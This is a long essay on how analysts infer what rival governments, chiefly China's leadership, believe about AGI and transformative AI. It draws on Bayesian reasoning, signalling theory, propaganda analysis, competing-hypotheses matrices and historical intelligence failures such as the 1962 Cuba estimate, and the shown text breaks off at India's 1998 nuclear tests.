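# Estimating what rival governments believe about transformative AI

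## What is being estimated, and why does it matter?

Governments set policy on artificial intelligence (AI) partly by guessing what rival governments expect from it. Outsiders cannot observe those expectations, so analysts infer them from what a government publishes, funds, buys and forbids. Intelligence services have long done similar work on missiles and war plans. Most of the work on AI concerns China. Analysts, many of them American, try to work out whether China's leaders expect machines to soon match or surpass people at mental work, and what those leaders would do in response.

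Much American policy already rests on an assumption about what rival governments believe about transformative AI. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he kept hearing from people who worry about AI safety: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China will not, so America cannot. Politicians use a shorter version. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told reporters in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Technology executives had been making a similar case since well before that. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper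 advertisement the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, telling him that America "Must Win the AI War".

The weak point is the claim that China will not slow down, a forecast that depends on what Chinese leaders think they would gain by pressing on and lose by stopping. Thompson found that people who relied on the claim had often not tested it. They would say "Now, I'm not a China expert, but…" and then defend American strategy anyway. The claim may still be true. China's leaders could refuse to slow down for reasons unrelated to superhuman machines, such as wanting better factories. But leaders who want better factories might trade away one dangerous line of research, which they probably would not do if they expected that research to decide the balance of power.

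### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes economies and the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. It is defined by its effects, so a government can expect it without expecting a machine with the full range of human abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all of it.

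AI might get from one to the other quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, described this process in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as already starting across the industry. In a later passage, quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he described a range from routine uses, such as writing code to filter data, to models that build their own successors without human involvement. He judged that AI could not yet do the latter but might in the near future.

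AGI is the least clearly defined of these terms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, treats it as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. Forecast dates depend heavily on which concept is used. The study cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a question about the same milestone could shift answers by ten to fifteen years. Many forecasts have since moved to the 2030s or earlier, but a foreign official's mention of "AGI by 2035" still conveys little until the analyst knows which AGI the official meant. Remarks in Chinese are even harder to interpret, because the usual term for AGI can also mean merely general-purpose AI.

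### The parts of a belief about AGI

"Does Beijing believe in AGI?" combines at least four questions. Do China's leaders think AGI is possible? When do they expect it? Do they think whoever gets it first will hold a lasting advantage? Do they think people can control it?

People who agree on the first two often disagree about the lasting advantage. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that a China with superintelligence could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave the US permanently subservient. Sheehan added that specialists in nuclear security find this very hard to accept. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that knowledge about AI leaks, rivals copy it rapidly, and the competition has no end point at which someone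 wins. Given these objections, a well-informed government could take AGI seriously and still reject the idea of a lasting advantage. Neither objection disproves the idea, particularly if self-improvement could widen a small lead faster than rivals can copy.

Beliefs about whether AI can be controlled matter just as much for policy. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also takes seriously the idea that superintelligence is coming, but he thinks making it safe would require many years of slowdown and wants a pause as soon as possible. The leaders of two governments could likewise agree that superintelligence is coming and still disagree about how hard it is to make safe and whether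 to pause.

A government can expect AGI soon and still see no reason to race for it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese AI companies see themselves as fast followers, which expect to build on the results once American companies have struggled with the hard problems of safety and security. If China's top leaders shared that outlook, they would think AGI possible and perhaps close. They would expect an American company to reach it first, but they would not mind very much, because a cheaper copy would follow within months. They would have no reason to launch an emergency programme, and Washington might be unable to distinguish them from a government that had never thought about AGI. If the same leaders came to believe that the first country to build AGI could disable their nuclear forces, they would have a motive for a crash programme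 or sabotage, even if they still expected AGI at the same time.

### What belief is not

Analysts can seldom observe what a government believes, and can easily mistake something more visible for it, most often capability. In a Lawfare article's account, the argument for racing China starts with the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a strong model, which seemed to show that China could match the best American systems. The argument then goes straight to the conclusion that the United States must race harder. DeepSeek's model was evidence of what Chinese engineers could build, but it gave little indication of what the Politburo, the Communist Party's body of some two dozen senior officials, expected AI to become. The opposite error is also possible, since a government short of chips may still firmly expect AGI.

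Ambitions differ from beliefs. A company can aim to build AGI, and a state can aim to lead the world in AI, without expecting to succeed by a given year. Policy is better evidence of belief because it takes money and effort, but the same policy can fit several beliefs. China's "AI+" plan, which promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, scientific research and other fields, would suit leaders who see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, but it would also suit leaders who expect AGI and want an economy ready to absorb it. Officials may tailor their rhetoric to an audience. An official who warns of a race may be asking for a budget, reassuring an ally or frightening a rival, and may believe the warning as well.

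### Whose belief counts

Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, advises in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* that anyone asking whether China takes AGI seriously should first specify which sense of AGI and which people in China they mean. The article opens with an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai with a joke about being "all about bubbles", then turns to "Way to AGI", an online guide that has drawn more than two million visitors. Qian counted 129 foreign information sources recommended by the guide, of which three focus explicitly on AGI. Much of the rest concerns Silicon Valley and ways of making money. An analyst who counted mentions of "AGI" would therefore find intense interest across China but learn almost nothing about what the state believes.

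The beliefs that matter most here are those of the few leaders who decide national policy. In China, that means above all Xi Jinping, along with the Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee. Ministries draft and carry out plans, and their officials have their own reasons to play a technology up or down. The beliefs of the companies and scientists who build the systems strongly affect what will exist in five years, because a laboratory can pursue AGI under a government that does not expect it. But those beliefs are a poor guide to what the government would risk for AGI.

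Treating all of these as one mind produces disagreements that are not real. The specialists Thompson cites can all be right, even where they seem to disagree, because they were describing different groups. Sheehan said that Xi sees AI as an enabler of a huge number of industries, and that China's political leaders, unlike many Americans, do not fit each new development into a story about approaching AGI. Chorzempa called himself an outlier for thinking Chinese companies are more committed to AGI and self-improvement than most people suppose. Thompson also quotes Qian, who finds that Chinese scientists imagine an AGI that emerges slowly, through robots and contact with the physical world. Analysts who ignore these differences could mistake a founder's ambition for Xi's, or take calm among leaders as proof that no laboratory is trying to build AGI.

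Chinese commentators make the same mistake about America. When Amodei called for slower progress and Johnson rejected a moratorium, Chinese experts cited in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) treated both positions as part of a single plan to contain China. The article appeared in *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, so it shows what Beijing is content to have people read, but it may not reflect how Xi sees the American debate.

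In what follows, "Beijing" and "Washington" are shorthand for leaderships in this narrow sense.

### Three readings

Three hypotheses about what a government's leaders believe cover most of the dispute. The near-term hypothesis is that they expect AGI within about five years and think it could decide the balance of power. The hedging hypothesis is that they think AGI is possible and prepare for it without planning on a date. They might fund several lines of research and make sure their best laboratories can get scarce chips. The ordinary-technology hypothesis is that they see AI as a powerful general tool, like electricity, and do not plan for AGI at all.

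A government can see AI as an ordinary technology and still care about it a great deal. Sheehan, whose description of Xi comes close to the ordinary-technology reading, also said that AI is far and away the technology China's leaders care about most. Governments can spend heavily on ordinary technologies such as electricity, so the readings are hard to tell apart by the size of a budget alone. The hedging reading is the hardest to rule out because it is compatible with nearly any moderate level of effort.

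Leaders who share any one of the three views may still disagree about whether they could control the AI. Those who hold the near-term view and trust their engineers to keep control have strong reason to race, while those who fear losing control may be the most eager for a deal. The fast followers described earlier do not fit neatly into the three views, since they might expect AGI within five years and still deny that it would be decisive.

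### Secrets and mysteries

The distinction between secrets and mysteries helps show how much a well-placed spy could settle. Joseph Nye explained it to a commission on American intelligence in *Testimony of Joseph Nye* (1996). Nye, a Harvard political scientist, had chaired the National Intelligence Council, which produces the US government's longer-range estimates. He said that secrets are things one can steal, such as the size of the warhead on the Soviet SS-20 missile. The answer to a mystery can't be stolen, because the people one would steal from don't know it either. His example was whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in Russia a year later, which Yeltsin himself did not know.

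Beliefs about AGI involve both secrets and mysteries. China's undisclosed spending on AI is a secret, and so is the text of a private briefing to the Politburo. What Xi would do if an American company announced AGI next spring is a mystery, and quite possibly he doesn't know himself. Whether he expects AGI within five years could be either. He may hold a firm view that he shares only in private, which someone could in principle steal. Or he may have heard conflicting advice and never had to choose, so there is no settled belief to find. A stolen memorandum would show what one official argued on one day. The possibility that Xi is undecided is a reason to take the hedging reading seriously, since an undecided leadership would behave much like a hedging one.

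Nye concluded that good analysis of mysteries comes largely from varied open sources. He compared these to the picture on the lid of a jigsaw puzzle, without which analysts cannot tell where the pieces obtained by spying belong. He suggested that secret information might supply 90 per cent of the answer on North Korea but 10 per cent on an environmental question. He also wanted several agencies working on each mystery, because analysts lean towards the needs of the people they serve. In perhaps eight cases out of ten, he said, the State Department's analysts are more optimistic and the Pentagon's more pessimistic, with the CIA's in between. Estimates of Beijing's beliefs about AI are open to the same bias.

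### The decisions that depend on it

The pace of development depends most on this estimate. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's position that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Lifland would pause first, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and the party "seems determined to race to superintelligence come what may". Most of this plan depends on someone judging the party's determination correctly, probably within months and on incomplete evidence.

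The case for export controls depends less on estimates of what Beijing believes than advocates' language suggests. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told a US Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Anthropic bases a similar case on the democracies' lead in compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Denying China chips limits what its laboratories can do, whatever Beijing believes. But the drawbacks of the controls depend on how Chinese leaders see AI. Leaders who see it as an industrial tool will treat the controls as harm to their trade and build substitutes. Leaders who expect AGI soon may see an attempt to shut them out of the technology that will decide the century, and take larger risks to get around the controls.

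Errors in these estimates could do the most damage in deterrence. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. Beijing would have this reason to act only if its leaders thought both that AGI was close and that the first country to build it would keep an advantage.

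Some agreements depend more than others on whether governments believe transformative AI is coming. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for AI incidents, and a government can want one merely because software fails. Leaders who doubt that AGI is coming might readily sign a treaty limiting the training of the most powerful models, since they would be giving up something they never planned to build. But they would have little reason to pay for inspections or to accept foreign inspectors in their own data centres.

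## How can outsiders infer a government's belief from its words and actions?

Suppose China forbids its leading AI researchers to travel abroad. Leaders who expected AGI soon might issue such a ban, but so might leaders who only feared losing engineers to foreign companies. An analyst therefore can't conclude that the leaders expect AGI soon just because the ban fits that belief. The analyst has to estimate how much more likely the ban would be if they expected AGI soon than if they did not, and can then use Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, to update the probability that they do.

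### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest with odds in place of probabilities. A hypothesis with a probability of 20% has odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

where P(E | H) means the probability of seeing E if H is true. The analyst starts with the prior odds, P(H) / P(not H), and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not H), which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The product is the posterior odds. Dividing those odds by one plus themselves gives a probability again.

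Suppose an analyst assigns a prior probability of 20% to the near-term reading, that China's leaders expect AGI soon and think it could be decisive. The table shows how four observations would change that probability. All the numbers are invented.

| Observation | Probability if the near-term reading is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speech calling AI vital to the nation | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 20% |
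| Exit controls on AI researchers | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 25% |
| State seizure of private compute | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 79% |
| No such seizure | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 15% |

Exit controls hardly move the estimate. The ratio of 1.33 raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.33, which takes the probability from 20% to 25%. (China has restricted some researchers' travel, but what that shows depends on how likely such restrictions really are when leaders expect AGI and when they don't.) A seizure of private compute would be much better evidence. The analyst thinks leaders who expected AGI would order one only three times in ten, but leaders who did not expect it would almost never do so. Since most believers would not seize anything either, the absence of a seizure lowers the estimate only to about 15%. Looking for a Chinese Manhattan Project and finding none is therefore only weak evidence that China's leaders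 do not expect AGI.

Suppose Xi Jinping gave a speech that led the news around the world. If he were equally likely to give it under every hypothesis about what his government believes, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the estimate would not change. This holds even for a very surprising speech: if it had one chance in a thousand under every hypothesis, an estimate of 20% would still be 20% afterward.

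The strongest indicators are also the most sensitive to error, because they depend on the very small probability that leaders who did not expect AGI would act the same way, which nobody can measure. If such leaders would seize compute one time in ten rather than one in fifty, the ratio falls from 15 to 3 and the estimate reaches only 43%. False reports also weaken the evidence. If there is a 5% chance that a rumour of a seizure would circulate when none had happened, the rumour has a probability of 0.335 under the near-term reading and 0.069 otherwise. Hearing it then raises the estimate to 55%, compared with 79% for a confirmed seizure.

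The alternative to the near-term reading combines two quite different hypotheses, hedging and ordinary technology. Suppose the analyst gives each of them 40%. If exit controls have a probability of 0.75 under hedging and 0.45 under ordinary technology, the average is still 0.6, and the near-term reading still rises from 20% to 25%. But hedging rises to 47% and ordinary technology falls to 28%. On these numbers, the controls mostly help to distinguish a government that takes AGI somewhat seriously from one that does not, and are much weaker evidence of whether it expects AGI soon.

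### Counting one policy twice

Analysts can multiply the likelihood ratios from separate pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent given the hypothesis. It is easy to break this condition. For example, the exit controls might come to light through two effects, with a company collecting its researchers' passports and Chinese speakers dropping out of a foreign conference. An analyst who treats these as two findings multiplies by 1.33 twice and gets 31%. With five such reports, the estimate passes 50%. But the effects all come from one decision, so the correct figure is still 25%. Once the analyst knows about the controls, the conference withdrawals are expected whatever the leaders believe, so their likelihood ratio is 1.

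The mistake is worse when the evidence is strong. If an analyst counted two effects of a single seizure of compute as separate evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 15, the estimate would rise to 98%.

Analysts can avoid counting related evidence twice by asking how much more likely each new item is under one hypothesis than the other, given what they already know. It also helps if analysts work independently. *Propanal* (Terrazas, 2021), a US Army thesis on the history of propaganda analysis, describes an early RAND study that called for the people who analysed foreign broadcasts to work apart from political analysts, so that their conclusions would count as separate evidence. If the two groups had shared their assumptions first, their agreement would have been weak evidence.

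### Signals and indices

Political scientists have spent decades studying when one government should believe another. Robert Jervis gave an influential answer in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), which separated signals from indices. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* explains that an actor can easily send signals of its intentions, while indices are evidence that is hard to fake, either because faking it would take too many resources or because it is too much a part of what the actor is. A minister's speech about leading the world in AI is a signal. The electricity that a country's data centres draw is closer to an index, since nobody can run the chips without it.

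Jervis also studied how actors manipulate indices. A government that knows foreign satellites watch its data centres can build empty halls or put the real ones elsewhere. An index is therefore most useful while the government does not know that outsiders are reading it. Once the government finds out, the index is more likely to appear when the hypothesis is false, and the likelihood ratio moves towards 1.

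*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) divides costly signals into two kinds. Leaders tie their hands when they make a threat or commitment that would be very damaging for them to abandon, usually because their own public would punish them for backing down. They sink costs when they spend money up front that they cannot recover, for instance by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind in equilibrium. Slantchev, who also models crises between states, argues that military moves do both at once, since an army at the border has already cost money and also makes it harder to back down.

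Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two kinds of costly signal to sunk costs and tied hands. Instalment costs are fixed costs that a government will have to pay in future, such as the upkeep of a base. Reducible costs are ones it has already paid but can recover if it does what it promised. In Quek's experiments, people judged how credible different signals were. Sunk costs, tied hands and instalment costs made a signal more credible than a free statement only when the costs were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. These results show which signals observers find convincing, but observers can also believe a dishonest signal.

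An expensive action is evidence of a government's belief only if it would cost more for a government without that belief. A ten-billion-dollar data centre that could be rented out to banks and online shops is weak evidence that a government expects AGI, because it would also pay for itself under a government that had never heard of AGI. A smaller centre that only made sense for training one enormous model would be better evidence.

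A statement can carry information even when making it takes no resources. Trager points out in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a threat can damage relations well beyond the matter in dispute. A government that cares little about an issue has reason to avoid that risk, so a private warning can be evidence that the government does care. If Chinese diplomats privately told Washington that they would treat an American AGI project as a threat to China's survival, the message would deserve attention for this reason.

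### Resolve and forecasts

Nearly all of this theory is about resolve, meaning how much a government is willing to risk or give up for something. The question about AGI is mostly about what a government expects to happen. Outsiders may learn nothing about those expectations from an action, even if it is entirely sincere and requires great sacrifice.

An action can signal a government's resolve without revealing what it expects to happen. Quek estimates that keeping American nuclear weapons at a single NATO base in Europe costs about $260 million a year, and treats the expense as a signal that the United States would defend its allies. The expense doesn't show that Washington expects a war in any particular year. If the State Department ordered diplomats' families out of an allied capital, that would reveal much more about what officials expected to happen soon, though much less about American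 resolve.

The actions most likely to reveal a government's belief about AGI are those whose value depends on when AGI arrives. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a government that cuts other programmes to buy as many as possible now is acting as though the next few years matter most. A government might also prepare for AGI's consequences in ways that sceptical leaders would have little reason to, such as hardening nuclear command systems against attacks that no present AI could carry out, or planning for sudden mass unemployment.

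The actions a government expects to keep secret are the most revealing of what it believes, because they are probably not meant to impress a rival. But they are also the actions outsiders are least likely to discover.

### Reading propaganda

A government's public words can be informative even when it chooses them to mislead, if the analyst can work out why it chose them. During the Second World War, a unit of the US Federal Communications Commission studied German radio and newspapers for signs of what the Nazi leaders were planning. In *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1956), Alexander George compared the unit's inferences with what historical records later revealed. He developed the work in a 1959 book, *Propaganda Analysis*.

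Some early analysts hoped to find one recurring link between propaganda and action, such as a particular campaign that came before every invasion. George set out a more indirect method. The analyst first asks what purpose the propagandist meant the words to serve, and then what the leaders must expect or intend for that purpose to make sense in their situation. At each step, the analyst also asks whether the broadcasts would have been different if the leaders had expected something else, which is the comparison a likelihood ratio expresses in numbers.

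A conclusion becomes less certain with each inference it depends on. If an analyst is 80% sure of each of three inferences and the errors are independent, there is about a 50% chance that all three are correct.

British analysts studied German propaganda that promised revenge with a new weapon, the future V-1 and V-2. According to the CIA's *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, a review of the 1959 book, they assumed that the propaganda ministry would not deliberately mislead the German people about something so important, and concluded that the weapon existed. They also assumed that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would not promise revenge more than three months before Germany could deliver it, which let them estimate when the Germans expected to use the weapon.

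The missiles took so long to arrive that some senior Allied officers wondered whether the launching sites in France were a hoax to draw off bombers. Goebbels's diary, which George used as a partial check, offers a better explanation. In September 1943 Hitler told Goebbels that British air raids had set the preparations back by four to eight weeks. This kind of analysis can show what leaders expect, but leaders can be wrong about their own programmes. A sound estimate that Beijing expected AGI by 2030 would not be evidence that AGI would arrive by then.

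In 1943, the FCC's analysts correctly inferred that Germany was not preparing an offensive on the Eastern Front on the scale of the previous two summers. An American general had come back from Washington in late May saying the Germans would soon attack on a "monstrous" scale, but their attack at Kursk that July was limited. The same unit had missed German thinking about North Africa in 1942. According to the CIA's reviewer, nobody had briefed its analysts to look for German worries about an Allied landing there, so they kept looking for signs of worry about a landing across the English Channel or in northern Europe.

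George also recognised that leaders sometimes choose not to prepare their public for what they plan to do. They have good reason to prepare the public for an act that would shock it, such as a declaration of war. They have much less reason to do so if the public would welcome the act, or if they doubt it will succeed and don't want to raise hopes. A government that says nothing about an AGI programme may therefore have none, or may have a secret one that it is unsure will succeed.

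### Departures from set phrases

Analysts can also learn from a break in routine. *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945*, Mercado's history of the American radio-monitoring service, quotes the service's first analytic report, dated 6 December 1941. The report noted that Radio Tokyo had become more hostile and, unlike in earlier periods of tension, was making no appeals for peace. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day. The missing appeals were more informative than the hostile tone, because Radio Tokyo had often been hostile before, but the report did not indicate where or when an attack would come.

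Communist governments were easier to read this way because their media repeated approved wording so faithfully. Chinese officials call these fixed formulations *tifa*. When editors across a country all print the same phrase, and then one day all drop a word from it, somebody senior has probably decided to change it. Analysts of Soviet and Chinese media therefore benefited from keeping long records of who used which phrase, in what order and for which audience, because a single striking sentence is hard to interpret without them.

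The method worked well in Korea. Terrazas describes how, on 1 November 1950, American analysts inferred from a very unusual Chinese propaganda campaign that at least 100,000 Chinese troops had entered the war. This was much closer to the truth than the estimate of about 18,000 "volunteers" that other intelligence organisations were reporting.

A stock warning also becomes weaker evidence each time a government issues it and then doesn't act. *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper, used the phrase "don't say we didn't warn you" before China's wars with India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979, and the phrase gained a grim reputation. The paper used it again in 2019, in a trade dispute over rare earth metals, and no war followed.

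The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was divided over how far to trust inferences from propaganda. Terrazas found that its Office of Current Intelligence would accept conclusions about the direction of the propaganda but called anything beyond that "dangerous" and "hazardous". The monitoring service eventually printed a warning on its reports that readers should test any inference drawn only from propaganda against other evidence. That advice seems right, because some of the successes credited to the method come from analysts rereading old broadcasts after they knew what had happened, when the important phrase is much easier to spot. One example is the claim that the method would have predicted Yugoslavia's break with the Soviet bloc weeks ahead.

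### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, wanted to prevent mistakes like the FCC's over North Africa. His procedure, the analysis of competing hypotheses, is meant to stop analysts from picking a favourite explanation and gathering support for it. It appears in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which collects articles he wrote between 1978 and 1986.

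In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer begins by having a group of people with different perspectives list the possible hypotheses, because individuals are poor at thinking of them all. The analysts then list the significant evidence and arguments for and against each one. They put these in a matrix, with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and work along each row asking how well that item fits each hypothesis. Heuer calls an item's usefulness for distinguishing between hypotheses its "diagnosticity", which a likelihood ratio can measure. A small matrix for Beijing, with imaginary evidence, might look like this:

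| Imaginary evidence | Near-term | Hedging | Ordinary technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders call AI a national priority | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Leaders order research on controlling AGI | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Spending stays flat after a rival's breakthrough | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |

In the later steps, analysts mostly try to disprove hypotheses. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH part 1)*, a guide for cybersecurity analysts, recommends first rating each item for credibility and relevance and deleting any with no diagnostic value, such as the top row of this table. After trying to disprove each hypothesis, analysts draw tentative conclusions and check whether the result depends on a few critical items that might be mistaken or planted. They report how likely each hypothesis is, including the less likely ones, and finally name future events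 that would show the estimate to be going wrong. The technique is meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already thinks, and psychologists have since tested whether it does (Dhami et al., 2019).

The table also shows a weakness of Heuer's matrix. Hedging wins because no entries count against it, but this is partly because it is vague. Bayes' rule handles vagueness better, because the probabilities a hypothesis assigns to all possible outcomes must add up to one. If hedging is compatible with rising, flat and falling budgets, it cannot make each of them highly probable, so any one of them supports it only modestly. Analysts who use the matrix to interpret Beijing's behavior should at least ask which outcomes hedging rules out.

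Analysts still have to judge whether an item "fits", and they may disagree. In his work on misperception, Jervis proposed that the more ambiguous the information, the more an observer's existing theory shapes how they read it. Yarhi-Milo, who studies how governments judge their adversaries' intentions, argues that individual biases and organisational interests influence which indicators people find credible, so political leaders and their intelligence services may attend to different ones. If the American Treasury and the CIA filled in the same matrix on China, they might well favour different hypotheses. Writing the judgements down lets each side see which row they disagree about, though it does not remove the disagreement.

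### Is it a belief or a goal?

The most serious objection to all these methods is that a government's behaviour depends on both its beliefs and its goals. A leadership that thinks AGI is quite likely but does not value it much may act exactly like one that thinks AGI is unlikely but wants it badly.

A simple model shows why. Suppose a programme to secure AGI works if AGI arrives within five years and is useless otherwise. A leadership will pay for the programme if it costs less than p × V, where p is the probability the leadership gives to AGI arriving in that time and V is the value it places on having AGI. A cautious believer has p = 0.5 and V = 20, while an ambitious sceptic has p = 0.1 and V = 100. Both will pay up to 10, so an outsider who sees only the programme cannot tell them apart, and a budget of any size gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between them. These numbers are again invented,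 but learning more about the budget would not solve the problem.

A government that funds a five-year AGI programme may expect AGI soon, or may think it unlikely soon but value it highly. Outsiders can sometimes tell which by watching the government choose between that programme and an equally expensive one that builds domestic chip factories, which will pay off only if AGI comes later. Suppose a believer gives a 50% chance to AGI within five years and a 30% chance to AGI later, and values it at 20. A sceptic gives 10% and 40%, but values it at 100. The five-year programme is worth 10 to both (0.5 × 20 and 0.1 × 100), so funding it doesn't distinguish them. The factories are worth 6 to the believer (0.3 × 20) and 40 to the sceptic (0.4 × 100), so only the sceptic would choose them. The value each leadership places on AGI multiplies both of its options equally, so its choice depends only on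 when it expects AGI.

Real choices are rarely this easy to interpret. A government may build factories because foreign export controls keep it from buying enough chips, and outsiders may then learn nothing about its forecast from that choice. It might also value an early AGI more than a late one, in which case V no longer cancels. The test works best when the government could take either route and both cost about the same.

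Analysts can also watch how a government responds to news about AI. When a surprising result makes AGI look closer or further away, a leadership's forecast will change, but its goals will probably stay much the same for a few months. If Beijing moved money towards large training runs after a breakthrough and back again after a well-publicised failure, its policy would seem to depend on its forecast. If it kept to the same plan throughout, ambition or habit would better explain the plan, unless the leaders had not found the news convincing. Analysts would also need to consider that Beijing might have increased spending because a rival's success wounded national pride.

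Plans made for other purposes may also help, since their writers gain little by exaggerating. A government that expected machines to do nearly all mental work within five years would have trouble defending a twenty-year plan to train more accountants. If such plans continued unchanged, that would be only modest evidence that China's leaders don't expect transformative AI soon, because a ministry may not know what Xi and his closest colleagues think.

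The most direct evidence would be a record of the leaders' own reasoning, such as a private forecast with a date and a probability, or minutes of their arguments over whether AGI was near. George had such a record in Goebbels's diary, but only after Germany had lost the war.

An American official who only wants to predict how much China will spend on AI next year can work from the combined effect of what China believes about AGI and how much it wants it, but a negotiator needs to separate the two. Evidence that AGI is further away, or harder to control, might persuade a cautious government that believes AGI is near to slow down. An ambitious government that already doubts AGI is near would be more likely to respond to an offer that reduced the benefit of getting there first.

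## Why have intelligence services misread what rivals believed?

Declassified estimates and inquiries show how inferences about a foreign leadership can go wrong. Four American cases are especially useful: Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, India's nuclear tests in 1998, Soviet fears of an American attack in the early 1980s, and Iraq's supposed weapons in 2002. The estimates on Cuba, India and the Soviet fears depended on judging what a rival thought or wanted. On Iraq, analysts were wrong about what a rival had, as Americans had been about the bomber and missile gaps of the 1950s, but partly because they misread why Iraq's leader was evasive.

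Governments seldom hold inquiries into estimates that turned out right, so these cases can show how estimates fail but not how often. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), Sherman Kent maintained that formal estimates had correctly predicted other governments' behaviour in hundreds of cases, but he ran the CIA's Board of National Estimates and was defending its best-known mistake.

### Cuba, September 1962

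In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union sharply increased its military shipments to Cuba. On 19 September the heads of the American intelligence agencies issued Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62, which judged that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. The analysts recognised that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage. But they thought a submarine base more likely, and considered either one "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". Soviet leaders had decided to send the missiles months before the estimate, and on 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

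The analysts had almost no direct evidence of this. Observers in Cuba sent more than a thousand reports in the six months before the photographs, and the CIA's inspector general later found eight that could relate to offensive missiles. Kent thought that only two or three of the eight should have given anyone pause, and none had reached his staff by 19 September. Aerial photography had also repeatedly disproved other reports from the ground.

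The analysts therefore relied on two arguments. The first was that Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, which was a fair reason to think missiles unlikely. The second concerned how Soviet leaders saw the United States. The analysts rightly noted in the estimate that Moscow's decision to send more offensive weapons would depend heavily on whether it thought it could do so without provoking an American military response. To judge this, they considered how angry Americans were about a communist Cuba and assumed that the Soviets "must be aware" of that anger. But the analysts knew the American mood because they were Americans. Kent later speculated that Soviet leaders had watched Washington accept setbacks at the Bay of Pigs, in Berlin and in Laos, and had concluded that its resolve was weakening.

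A example with invented numbers shows how much depended on that assumption. Suppose there was a 60% chance that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would send missiles if he thought Washington would tolerate them, and a 2% chance if he expected a forceful response. An analyst who was 95% sure that Khrushchev expected a forceful response would put the chance of missiles at about 5%. An analyst who was only 70% sure would put it at about 19%, with the same evidence from Cuba.

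Kent's explanation was that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He took some comfort from the fact that Washington reacted just as his analysts had expected and Moscow had to admit that it had misjudged the Americans. This is a weak defence, because Khrushchev acted on what he believed about Washington, and Kent's analysts needed to get that belief right whether or not it was true. Analysts who assume that a rival is as well informed as they are will misjudge its beliefs whenever it is badly informed.

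Kent suggested one way that could happen. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, must have sensed how Americans felt about Cuba and may well have reported it. But the Kremlin prized stolen secrets, so it may have paid little attention to a report anyone could have put together from newspapers and speeches in Congress.

Kent had no patience with critics who told him to see the world through Soviet eyes, and compared them to people who tell pastry cooks that wheat flour is useful. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, concludes from the case that analysts can know about mental traps and still fall into them.

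### India, May 1998

The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) came to power in India in March 1998, having promised in its manifesto to re-evaluate nuclear policy and exercise the option to add nuclear weapons to India's forces. India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May. American intelligence gave no warning of the tests. "We did not get it right. Period," the CIA's director, George Tenet, said in *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (1998).

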